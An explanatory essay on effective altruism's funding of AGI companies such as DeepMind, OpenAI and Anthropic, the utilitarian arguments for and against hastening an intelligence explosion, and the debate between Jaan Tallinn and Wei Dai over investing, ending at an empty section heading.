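# Why effective altruists have mostly not funded AGI startups, and the utilitarian case for and against hastening the singularity

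## What are effective altruists, AGI and the singularity, and what is in dispute?

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. It grew out of a 1972 argument by the philosopher Peter Singer that anyone who agrees it is right to ruin one's clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives in other countries, because distance makes no moral difference. The movement took shape in the late 2000s. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left jobs in finance in 2007 to start GiveWell, which analyses how much good charities do. Two years later, the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give at least 10% of their income to fight global poverty. The movement's main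 causes today are global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk, which includes AI.

Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) points out that EA has no leader or spokesperson. "Effective altruists" therefore covers a loose set of people who identify with the movement and funders who follow its reasoning. ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026) lists among the movement's patrons Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who gives through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), and Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype.

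Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. An AGI company is a firm whose stated aim is to build AGI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. The singularity is the supposed period of very rapid change that would follow once AI can improve AI.

### Is a singularity plausible?

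The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at such activities could design still better machines, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Vernor Vinge in 1993 and Ray Kurzweil in 2005 popularized the idea.

The best-known philosophical attack on the idea of a singularity is *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), by David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University. Thorstad first defines the hypothesis as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until there is a fundamental break in human history, usually because machines have become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years even if intelligence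 doubled every two years. Most advocates therefore assume faster, hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a finite date. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

Thorstad claims that nobody has produced the strong evidence that such a strong conclusion needs, though he does not say it is physically impossible. He also argues that the history of research points the other way, because good ideas become harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research yielded over forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Chipmakers kept doubling the capacity of their hardware between 1971 and 2014, but only by putting ever more labour and capital into research as its productivity fell eighteenfold. He also cites a 1960 model that fitted the growth of world population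 well but implied an infinite population by 2026.

An earlier working paper of the same title (Thorstad 2022) adds engineering constraints. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps can run faster and the rest cannot, the whole becomes at most ten times faster, so a single bottleneck can slow the process. Energy, capital and the size of atoms also set limits. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in measures such as the Elo rating, the standard score for strength at chess. This last point is weaker than it looks. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. The same progress in chess is therefore linear in Elo and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and whether it counts as slow depends on the scale.

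Thorstad's point about ideas is the serious one. Until recently there was little direct evidence to answer it, but some now comes from Anthropic's figures about its own product, Claude. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Code is a poor proxy for research, and Anthropic concedes that people are still better at choosing which problems to work on. A more telling measure is the share of research tasks that Claude "leads", meaning that it completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic put that share at 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not work without human supervision in any area Anthropic measured.

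In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use evidence of this kind to reply to Thorstad. They accept that ideas get harder to find. But if AI does the research, each improvement in AI also enlarges the research workforce, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. The returns to research effort, *r*, measure this balance once AI research is fully automated. Progress fades if *r* is below 1, continues at the same rate if *r* is exactly 1, and accelerates if *r* is above 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. If *r* stayed at those levels and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

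Computing power and training time could also slow or prevent an explosion. Researchers need computing power to test ideas. Chan and colleagues say that the limited data rule out an explosion through software alone if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow, but they do not know whether experiments do. Training runs can also take three months or more.

AI progress is not yet accelerating under its own power. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that this would begin if a one-point gain on a common index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the productivity gain per point at roughly 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, but think it has been rising.

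This partly answers Thorstad, who complains that the philosopher David Chalmers defended explosive growth with a single observation from the early history of computing, which doesn't show whether such growth would last. The estimates of *r* are much better evidence, but they too come from a limited stretch of history, and Ord shows that returns measured over a finite period aren't enough to determine whether a process will explode. Ord also finds that a true mathematical singularity is hard to get, because the time from one AI system to its successor would have to shrink towards zero. He thinks it is more likely to stop shrinking at some minimum. He expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth, followed by a plateau at some high level, to be easier to reach.

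So the hypothesis that Thorstad attacks remains unproven, while a milder one, in which years of progress fit into months, has become respectable. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad complained that people who retreat to a "weak" singularity are making a different claim, which needs its own defence. He is right, but the milder claim is enough for the argument about timing. Both sides of that argument presuppose that something like a singularity can happen. Those who want AI sooner expect enormous benefits from it, and those who want it later expect dangers of similar size. They would have little to argue about if AI turned out to be just one more useful technology.

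### How utilitarians count

Utilitarians judge an action by its effects on wellbeing. Since they rarely know those effects in advance, they use expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building AGI now brings a 90% chance of a future worth 100 units and a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing. The expected value is 0.90 × 100 = 90. Suppose also that waiting ten years reduces the value of the good future to 97 units but raises its probability to 95%. The expected value of waiting is then 0.95 × 97 = 92.15, so waiting is better. If waiting raises the probability only to 92%, its expected value is 0.92 × 97 = 89.24, so building now is better. Much of the dispute over timing is about how much value a delay would lose and how much it would raise the chance of success.

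The answer depends on whose wellbeing counts. Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome has the most total wellbeing, whoever has it and whenever they live. A future with twice as many equally happy people is therefore twice as good. On a person-affecting view, only benefits and harms to particular people count. In models of AI timing, these are usually people who already exist. The absence of later generations is then no loss to anyone, but a cure that arrives too late for someone alive today is a loss to that person.

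Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main, or the main, moral consideration today. One can hold it without being a utilitarian, but it easily appeals to total utilitarians because most of the people who could ever live have not been born yet. It directs attention to existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could hold. In the example above, the 10% chance of catastrophe is an existential risk.

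### The puzzle

Advanced AI might cure diseases, end poverty and eventually support a vast number of flourishing lives. Chan and colleagues, who also take the dangers seriously, think an intelligence explosion could bring such benefits forward by years or decades. A utilitarian who expects this seems to have a reason to pay for AGI to arrive sooner, just as GiveWell's donors pay for malaria nets to arrive sooner. Effective altruists are unusually likely to take the premise seriously, yet most of their AI-related donations go to making AI safe. Jacob Haimes, who hosts Into AI Safety, estimates that funders spent about $180 million on AI safety in 2024, of which some $136 million came from Open Philanthropy. There are large exceptions on the investment side, since donors from the movement also helped finance Anthropic's start.

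The utilitarian case for hastening the singularity is different from that of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that began on Twitter in 2022. Its name plays on effective altruism, and its best-known founder is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who posted as "Beff Jezos". Its founding texts base their case on thermodynamics and markets. They describe life, commerce and intelligence as ways in which matter captures and uses ever more energy, and call for people to help this process along rather than try to steer it from above. This growth is close to being e/acc's goal, whereas utilitarians value it only as a means to wellbeing. A utilitarian who favours acceleration should therefore change sides on learning that a delay would produce more wellbeing in total. The two camps do sometimes borrow from each other. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who is sympathetic to e/acc, wrote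 in 2023 that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, a claim that utilitarians can examine on their own terms.

The utilitarian puzzle also conflates two questions: whether a world with AGI would be better than one that never builds it, and whether it would be better to have AGI sooner or later. Someone may be certain that AGI would be wonderful and still prefer it in 2050 to 2030, if twenty more years of safety research would make a catastrophe much less likely. Someone else may dread AGI and still prefer a careful company building it soon to a reckless one building it a little later.

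The counterfactual effect of one more investor is the difference their money makes to the date, compared with what would have happened without it. Haimes puts private investment in AI in 2024 at $150 billion, so a donor who added $10 million would have added one part in 15,000. That fraction is a poor guide to the effect, because an early investment in a company that nobody else will back can matter far more than its size suggests, while a late investment in a popular funding round may only displace another investor. If the investment would not change the date, the arguments for speed and for delay give no reason either to make it or to refuse it.

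## Have effective altruists in fact stayed away from AGI companies?

Effective altruists have not stayed away from AGI companies, although the claim that they have has some truth in it. People from the movement helped to finance DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the best-known AGI companies, and led Anthropic's first two funding rounds. How true the claim is depends on what kind of funding each company received and who decided to provide it.

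A grant gives the funder no share of any later profit, whereas equity makes the funder a part-owner who gains if the company does well. If a wealthy effective altruist buys shares with his own money, that is evidence only of his own judgment. A payment by a grantmaking institution is better evidence of how the movement reasons, because its staff are supposed to compare each grant with other ways of doing good. In practice, personal and institutional funding overlap, since a handful of rich people supply most of the movement's money.

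We can't tell whether effective altruists chose to avoid AGI companies by counting how many have invested. Young technology companies sell their shares privately, mostly to professional and wealthy investors, so the great majority of effective altruists never had the chance to buy a stake in Anthropic.

### From the Singularity Institute to OpenAI

In the 2000s a utilitarian who wanted to influence advanced AI had few places to send money. The best known was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to hasten superintelligence. Yudkowsky soon came to think that superintelligence would be dangerous unless someone first worked out how to make it safe, and the institute turned to that problem.

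On an early web forum for utilitarians, one member who was inclined to donate to the institute explained why and invited others to criticize the reasoning. The member argued that research was worth paying for because humans might one day affect far more sentient beings than have ever lived on Earth, and a better understanding of questions such as which beings can suffer could completely change which actions look best. The member granted that a singularity might be highly improbable, that the institute might have almost no influence on it, and that "friendly" AI might be unachievable, but thought the stakes large enough to outweigh all three doubts. The member found it harder to dismiss the worry that even a superintelligence friendly to humans might spread wild animals, and their suffering, across the universe, so the money might do more good promoting concern for animals. The reasoning did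 not involve making AI arrive sooner.

Jaan Tallinn went further and invested in a company. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*, he was sceptical about the dangers of AI until he spent four hours with Yudkowsky in March 2009. He then became an early financial supporter and board member of DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis and two colleagues founded in London in 2010 to build general AI, and which Google bought in 2014. So the first large exception to the claim that effective altruists stayed away from AGI companies is almost as old as the movement, and it was a private investment by a man who already feared the technology. By 2023 Tallinn had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, including AI companies.

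He did not invest in OpenAI. Semafor reports that he offered to pay for its safety research and met its staff regularly, but in the end gave it nothing. Open Philanthropy did give OpenAI a grant, which began in 2017 and which News 24's *Dustin Moskovitz d'Asana est optimiste sur l'IA mais préoccupé par les risques* puts at $30 million over three years. The money formally came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. But Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* explains that Good Ventures has no staff of its own and that the couple work closely with Open Philanthropy, which they helped to found. The grant was therefore an institutional decision by the movement's largest grantmaker.

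Open Philanthropy's stated reason at the time was to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. It got a board seat, which Holden Karnofsky, one of its founders, held from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI was then a little-known nonprofit, so the grant bought no shares. By 2023 the company was worth about $30 billion and Good Ventures owned none of it. The grant is consistent with the view that effective altruists care about safety first. But whatever the donor hoped to get in return, OpenAI could spend the $10 million a year on salaries and computers, and if the money enlarged the lab, it may have brought AGI slightly closer.

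Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before she helped to found Anthropic, and he has acknowledged a financial interest in both companies through her. He now works at Anthropic too. These ties don't show that the 2017 grant was bad, but they mean that the institution's record is not wholly separate from the private interests of the people who ran it.

### Anthropic's first two rounds

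In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million in a Series A, a startup's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Anthropic described itself as an AI safety and research company, but it was also an AGI company, though an unusually cautious one. It planned to spend the money on developing large-scale AI systems, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said its goal was to build "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and then deploy them.

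Moskovitz seems more likely to have invested in Anthropic privately than through Open Philanthropy, though accounts differ. NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity* reports that he took part through Open Philanthropy, which would mean that the movement's largest institution had bought into an AGI company. But Anthropic's announcement lists him by name and does not mention Open Philanthropy. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* repeats a later account from the couple's spokesperson, which also treats the stake as theirs.

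The buyers were not all individuals. The Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Polaris Ventures, also bought shares. It is a nonprofit that funds work on the dangers of new technology and has close links to the movement.

Tallinn led the deal but worried that another competitor might speed up the race. He argued for giving a seat on Anthropic's board to Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, rather than taking it himself. A private investment could thus give someone from an effective altruist organization a say in how a company was run, as the OpenAI grant had.

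The second round, in 2022, was far bigger. According to the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Anthropic raised $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the movement's most famous donor. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh took part, and Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. FTX provided about $500 million of the total and received non-voting shares.

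FTX bought its stake in Anthropic as a business investment, while Bankman-Fried made his charitable grants through a separate body, the FTX Future Fund. But the stake was so large that it is hard to leave out of an account of effective altruists and AGI. FTX supplied about 71% of the $704 million that Anthropic raised in its first two rounds.

Later investors soon put in far more. Google had invested $300 million by the spring of 2023. *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the venture capital firm Lightspeed led a $3.5 billion round in March 2025. That round was about five times the size of the first two combined. If effective altruists' money brought AGI closer, it probably had most of its effect in 2021 and 2022, when Anthropic was a new company with few backers. It is hard to know whether other investors would have stepped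 in then, though Schmidt's investment in the first round suggests that some might have.

### What became of the shares

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), and that price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives its value at the time of the Series A as $623 million, which implies a rise of about 2,400-fold in five and a half years. The data firm PitchBook estimates the starting value at $461 million, which would make the rise larger. The first investors' shares gained less than the company as a whole, because every later round created new shares and so reduced the fraction of the company that each old share represented.

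Tallinn holds his stake through his investment firm, Metaplanet. He told Äripäev in September 2025 that several later funding rounds had heavily diluted it, and its size is not public. Press reports suggest that his gain could run to tens of billions of dollars. Each 1% of Anthropic was worth $15 billion at the listing price, so a small remaining share would be enough for a gain that large. In 2024, Äripäev estimated his entire fortune at €474 million. According to people familiar with the investment, he had not expected to make a profit.

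A spokesperson for Moskovitz and Tuna told The New York Times that in 2025 the couple had moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit so as not to profit from it personally. The decision fits what Moskovitz told an interviewer in 2023, that he saw a big risk in AI and spent a lot of time thinking about it. The spokesperson did not name the nonprofit, which makes the stake difficult for outsiders to trace. The nonprofit now has a financial interest in Anthropic's success.

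The movement did not benefit from the largest purchase, FTX's stake in Anthropic. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and Bankman-Fried went to prison for fraud. In 2024, before most of the rise in Anthropic's value, the managers of the bankrupt company sold the shares for about $1.3 billion to help repay customers and other creditors. Charities that had counted on the Future Fund lost that funding, and some recipients of its earlier grants faced claims for repayment.

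Anthropic's founders are harder to classify. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* traces several links to the movement. Dario Amodei and cofounder Jack Clark signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Ben Mann, an early leader of the company, published an essay in 2019 on why he identified as an effective altruist. Dario and Daniela Amodei have since distanced themselves from the movement, but the connection remains strong among the staff. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in February 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence group combined.

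If these people count as effective altruists, then effective altruists have not only funded a leading AGI company but also helped to start it and gone to work there. If only those who still accept the label count, the founders are excluded, but many employees and the early investors still count.

Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares in the company. Those shares were worth $112 billion at the listing price, fourteen times the $8 billion that Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the pledge as voluntary and revocable, according to Sataua (2026) in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Each founder sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering for about $280 million and kept between 237 and 241 million shares. Nearly all the promised wealth therefore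 depends on the share price, which closed at about $97 on the first day and had fallen to $85 by the following afternoon.

More money may come from Anthropic and its employees. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund and matches its employees' gifts of shares, though many employees can't sell or donate most of their holdings until the spring of 2027. Not all of the money will go to effective altruist causes. For example, one founder is due to donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children.

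### How the sums compare with money for AI safety

Open Philanthropy had given more than $300 million to reduce the risks of advanced AI by 2023, spread over more than 170 grants. The Chronicle of Philanthropy later put the total at more than $580 million. The OpenAI grant makes up about 5% of that total. It was large for a single grant; Open Philanthropy's support for an AI safety centre at the University of California, Berkeley, came to $5.56 million. But it was one early payment in a programme that otherwise mainly built up a field of safety researchers.

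Counting equity changes the comparison a great deal, because FTX's $500 million purchase was bigger than everything Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety by 2023. The rest of Anthropic's first two rounds came to $204 million, some of it from Schmidt and other outsiders, so other effective altruists put in less than that. Whether effective altruists have put "a lot" of money into AI companies therefore depends largely on whether one counts Bankman-Fried. He was a sincere enough member of the movement to be one of its leading funders, though hardly anyone in it would now defend his judgement.

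A grant is also a greater sacrifice than an equity investment of the same size. The donor never gets the money back, whereas an investor may get back many times as much and then give it away. This difference hardly affects whether AGI comes sooner, though, because the company can spend either kind of money on computing power.

Some people have funded both AGI companies and AI safety work. Tallinn led Anthropic's first round and is also the main source of money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports organisations working on existential risk. Coefficient Giving's money still comes overwhelmingly from Moskovitz's Facebook fortune. But The Next Web notes that the next tier of funding for independent scrutiny of AI comes from equity in two of the companies being scrutinised. A fall in the value of AI shares would therefore shrink the budget for checking AI systems.

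Nan Ransohoff, who leads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the valuations of leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. She thought the figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors paid out faster. Even a small part of that would exceed the most the movement has ever spent on AI safety in a year. Even effective altruists who never invested in AI companies may soon depend on money from AI shareholders.

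Some safety organisations have rules about taking such money. METR, a nonprofit that tests how capable and dangerous AI systems are, told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, accepts money from large AI companies. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI have not published a conflict-of-interest policy on gifts from employees of leading AI companies. These policies cover who may give to a nonprofit and don't restrict what donors invest in.

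### Mechanize and the reaction to it

Tallinn and Moskovitz backed Anthropic while worrying about AI, whereas Mechanize's founders openly want AI to progress faster. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who had all worked at Epoch AI, announced the company in April 2025. Its long-term aim is to automate all work in the economy. It builds simulated workplaces for training AI models on job tasks, so it supplies AGI companies rather than competing with them.

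Most of its announced backers came from the technology industry, including Patrick Collison of Stripe and Jeff Dean of Google. One backer, the fund manager Marcus Abramovitch, was an active effective altruist. Barnett said that none of the philanthropic money he had received went into the company.

The news angered many people in the movement. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI, called Barnett a "sellout and traitor" on X. Barnett replied that he still considered himself an effective altruist because he supported most of the movement's principles, including concern for foreigners and animals. He disagreed with most of the movement only about whether to speed AI up or slow it down. He thought many effective altruists had come to treat opposition to acceleration as a sacred value, although it rested on uncertain factual assumptions.

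Some of Barnett's critics thought he had abused the trust of funders. They argued that donors had paid Epoch to study trends in AI so that others could make it safer, and that its former staff were now using what they had learned to advance it. Barnett denied that he had diverted any grant, and said that Mechanize had no plans to make meaningful use of the benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. One critic found the word "meaningful" too vague to settle the matter. Another worried that if researchers who take safety money go on to found companies like Mechanize, funders will become less willing to support people who disagree with them.

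A second complaint was less about Epoch. Barnett had called his position an academic disagreement, and one effective altruist replied that founding a company is no longer academic. This critic wrote that a society can let philosophers argue that existence is bad and still crack down on serial killers. On this view, the movement should tolerate arguments for acceleration but not attempts to bring it about.

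Others defended Barnett, who had publicly argued against slowing AI down for more than two years before he started the company, and so could hardly have betrayed the cause by starting it. Several people thought Elmore's attack was unreasonable, and some denied that she represented the movement, whose members often regard groups like PauseAI as fringe. One defender saw the relationship between Epoch's funders and the founders of Mechanize as a fair exchange between people whose values only partly overlapped.

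An online quarrel is weak evidence about a whole movement, because angry people are more likely to write. It does suggest an informal norm that is narrower than a ban on investing in AGI. Anthropic's employees attend the movement's conferences, and its early investors remain among the movement's patrons. Mechanize's critics objected that it set out to speed up AI after safety donors had helped pay for its founders' earlier work. Not everyone accepts this distinction between the two companies. Elmore has also accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests.

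Effective altruists have funded AGI companies, but they have seldom done so to make AGI arrive sooner, and those who try can expect hostility from many others in the movement. The movement's main grantmaker has spent far more on AI safety than on AGI companies, and its $30 million grant to OpenAI was meant to buy influence over safety. A few rich people connected with the movement bought equity in AGI companies, and they supplied most of Anthropic's first $704 million.

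## What reasons do they give for refusing or agreeing to invest?

In 2025 Jaan Tallinn and Wei Dai argued online about whether someone who fears AI should buy shares in an AGI company. Tallinn had led Anthropic's first funding round, and Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, had turned down an invitation to invest in it. Both think advanced AI could destroy humanity, but they disagree about what an investor contributes besides money.

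### Tallinn's case for investing

Tallinn is worried about AI, but his policy is roughly to invest in it and spend the proceeds on AI safety. People often ask him why, and he thinks they usually assume, wrongly, that AI would arrive much later without his money. He gave three reasons for the policy. First, prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so if he had refused, venture capitalists would probably have financed Anthropic from the start, as they did several other companies founded by people who left OpenAI. Second, he gives away more when he is richer. Third, the world needs his donations more if AI progresses quickly, which is also when AI shares are likely to do well.

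Two years earlier, in 2023, he had given Semafor a different reason, saying he wanted "to displace money that doesn't care". On this view a startup raises about the same amount whoever invests, so a worried investor replaces an indifferent one and will press for caution without making the company richer. The plan works only if that pressure makes the company more cautious, and Tallinn judged that it had failed. He was disappointed that Anthropic and other AI companies he had funded did not sign an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded, calling for a six-month pause in AI research. Anthropic's Jack Clark replied that the company never signs petitions. Tallinn still thought Anthropic more careful than its rivals and gave it credit for holding back its chatbot, Claude, to deal with safety concerns. But he was not sure that anyone should be building such systems,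 and he wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train them.

He still seeks some influence. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* quotes him saying he invests in AI companies simply so that he can be there and talk to people. Dustin Moskovitz gives a similar reason. Jacobine's *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026) quotes his statement to The New York Times that he and his wife invested in Anthropic "to promote safety". He was also a non-voting observer on its board. He now worries publicly that Anthropic, and AI in general, is moving too fast for society to control.

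Outsiders can't easily tell what this access achieved. The public wouldn't see a private conversation that prevented a bad decision, so the failure over the pause letter does not prove that Tallinn had no effect. But neither investor claims to have slowed the company down, and both now say that AI is moving too fast.

Later investors have less reason to hope for influence. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic's founders together hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. People who buy ordinary shares on the Nasdaq cannot outvote the founders or the trust, so they get a financial return but almost no control.

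The financial return is now the strongest part of Tallinn's case. CzechCrunch, citing Forbes estimates, reports that he put about $60 million into Anthropic over two rounds and that his stake was worth $15.6 billion at the listing price, about 260 times as much. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he does about half his giving, made $41 million in grants in 2024, so the stake could pay for about 380 years of grants at that rate. But profit is unlikely to have been his main reason for investing in 2021, since he reportedly did not expect any.

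### Wei Dai's case for declining

Wei Dai declined because he did not want to contribute to existential risk. His main concern was that investing would signal his support for two claims he did not believe: that starting another AGI company was a good idea for safety, and that Anthropic's leaders could be trusted to be careful enough. Anthropic had invited some effective altruists and people from the related rationalist community to invest, and he suspected that it wanted their implicit endorsement.

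Wei Dai considered a kinder explanation, that Anthropic wanted safety-minded people to hold it to account. But as he remembers the deal, small investors would have bought in through a special purpose vehicle, a company that pools their money and appears as a single shareholder. Its manager, who was not known for worrying about AI, would have cast all the votes. Wei Dai accepts that startups often use this arrangement, but they can also pass the votes through to the individual investors. Anthropic did not offer that, so he would have lent it his name without any say in how it was run.

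He also wanted to avoid a conflict of interest, because he feared that owning shares would bias what he thought and said in Anthropic's favour. Another participant added that investors stand to lose a great deal of money if they call for regulation that would reduce Anthropic's value, and that they join a social circle where people will press them to take the company's side.

One reply was that an investor can buy the shares and publicly state his doubts. On this view, his money is trivial compared with everyone else's, and refusing to invest on principle could start a "purity spiral" in which people compete to be the most morally pure. The critic answered that a company would probably exclude an outspoken investor from its next funding round, and that investors know this without being told.

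The record of the best-known investors only partly supports this worry. Tallinn has said publicly that perhaps nobody should do what Anthropic does, and Moskovitz has not kept quiet either. But Tallinn made his remarks to Semafor after he had invested in both of the early rounds, so they do not show that an open critic would have been allowed to invest. We also cannot know what either man would have said if he had owned nothing. Exame's *Ela largou o jornalismo, casou com um bilionário do Facebook* (2025) reports that Moskovitz and his wife gave up their stake to avoid conflicts of interest, so he evidently takes the problem seriously.

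Wei Dai withheld his endorsement by refusing to invest, but for a long time he didn't warn anyone, and hardly anybody knew he had refused. He had based his view of Dario Amodei's attitude to safety on a private document Amodei had written, and he thought it would be bad manners to discuss it openly. As far as he recalls, he first mentioned the refusal in public in 2023.

The refusal also cost Wei Dai a fortune, and he has pointed out that if everyone with his scruples refuses, people without them will have most of the money, and with it more say over what happens next. Some AI researchers hope that well-meaning people can keep up with reckless ones by copying whatever makes the reckless ones powerful, but people can't copy a profitable investment if they think making it is wrong.

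This led to a dispute about whether early investors deserve their gains. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies build AGI under government rules, with shareholders from all over the world. Wei Dai objected that this would reward founders and early investors for having made the world more dangerous. Bostrom replied, according to *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique*, that society does not now tax people for raising existential risk, and that it may be bad to punish them afterwards for following the incentives they had when they invested. He would rather use moral praise and blame, although he thinks his model is compatible with higher taxes on enormous gains. Another reader suggested that the leaders of an AGI project should permanently give up the chance to own more than a few million dollars, but worried that leaders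 without wealth would be easier for richer people to control.

### Did the endorsement matter more than the money?

Tallinn's argument that others would have invested anyway applies better to his money than to his endorsement. A venture capitalist's dollar buys as much computing power as his, but his investment also shows researchers who are worried about AI that a respected person in their own circle approves of the company. Some critics therefore think the early investors' names mattered more than their money.

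The critic who raised the conflict of interest also argued that most of Anthropic's early talent joined because safety people seemed to endorse the company. In this critic's view, the endorsement accounts for a large part of Anthropic's value, and more investment from the same circle would have strengthened the effect. Another critic thought that Anthropic would have found it harder to start up if Tallinn and Moskovitz had not invested, and might have lost much of its support if the wider community had opposed it.

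Tallinn firmly rejects the claim about money, saying that the founders would certainly have raised as much without him, perhaps at a higher valuation. His impression is that they chose investors like him because they did not want venture capitalists' desire for profit to play a big part in their early strategy. The second critic then accepted that Anthropic could probably have raised a few hundred million dollars anyway. Tallinn is less sure about recruitment. He finds it plausible, but not clear, that being able to point to "aligned" investors helped Anthropic hire its first staff.

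There is little evidence on whether the investors' endorsement attracted staff. One employee who joined in 2021 wrote that he did so because he thought Anthropic an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well. That suggests safety attracted at least some of the staff, but not that the shareholders did. Researchers who had worked with the founders at OpenAI had better evidence about them than any investor could supply, so the endorsement probably mattered more to people who did not know the founders.

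If Tallinn is right about the founders' motives, his money also gave them more freedom than a venture capitalist's would have to decide when to put safety before profit. Whether that was good for the world depends on how they used that freedom and how long they had it. The early shareholders can't have protected it for many years, because later investors put in so much more money.

### One investor or a whole group?

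Suppose a startup wants $100 million and asks ten worried investors for $10 million each. If one refuses, an outsider replaces the money and the startup still raises the full amount. If all ten refuse, outsiders supply only $60 million. Each investor can truthfully say that their own money makes no difference, although the ten together add $40 million.

In ordinary reasoning about consequences, a person considers what a single act will cause, which in this example is nothing. Under functional decision theory, which has many followers among people who worry about AI, people should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons the same way, so each of the ten investors should weigh the $40 million.

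Tallinn conceded that the criticism of his investing is fair from this point of view, and cited Wei Dai's refusal to invest as an example. But Wei Dai did not accept the argument himself. He thinks decision theory is too unsettled for anyone to know how to apply such ideas in practice, so he relies mainly on standard game theory and common-sense ethics. He guesses that different people's choices are hardly linked at all in the way the argument requires, because people differ in how much risk they accept, what they think is right and how far they trust AI companies.

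Tallinn explained that he had used the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies and how they would apply to people like oneself. The disagreement is then about how many people are similar enough for such a policy to apply to them. Another participant added that the theory can link a person's choice only to the choices of others who also follow it, so a venture capitalist who has never heard of it will invest regardless of what Tallinn does.

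The looser version of the argument does not need an unusual decision theory. Worried investors know each other and can talk before they decide, and they can see when one of them leads a funding round. Tallinn says his policy resembles those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute. One critic wished these investors had agreed not to help another AGI company start, though he admitted that this would have alienated Anthropic's founders and meant giving up influence and profits.

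An investor who belongs to such a group should estimate how much outsiders would have supplied if the whole group had stayed away, which is harder than estimating the effect of a single refusal. Outsiders might easily have replaced Tallinn's $60 million, but it is much less certain that they would also have replaced the rest of the effective altruists' money in 2021 and 2022.

### When a project may do harm

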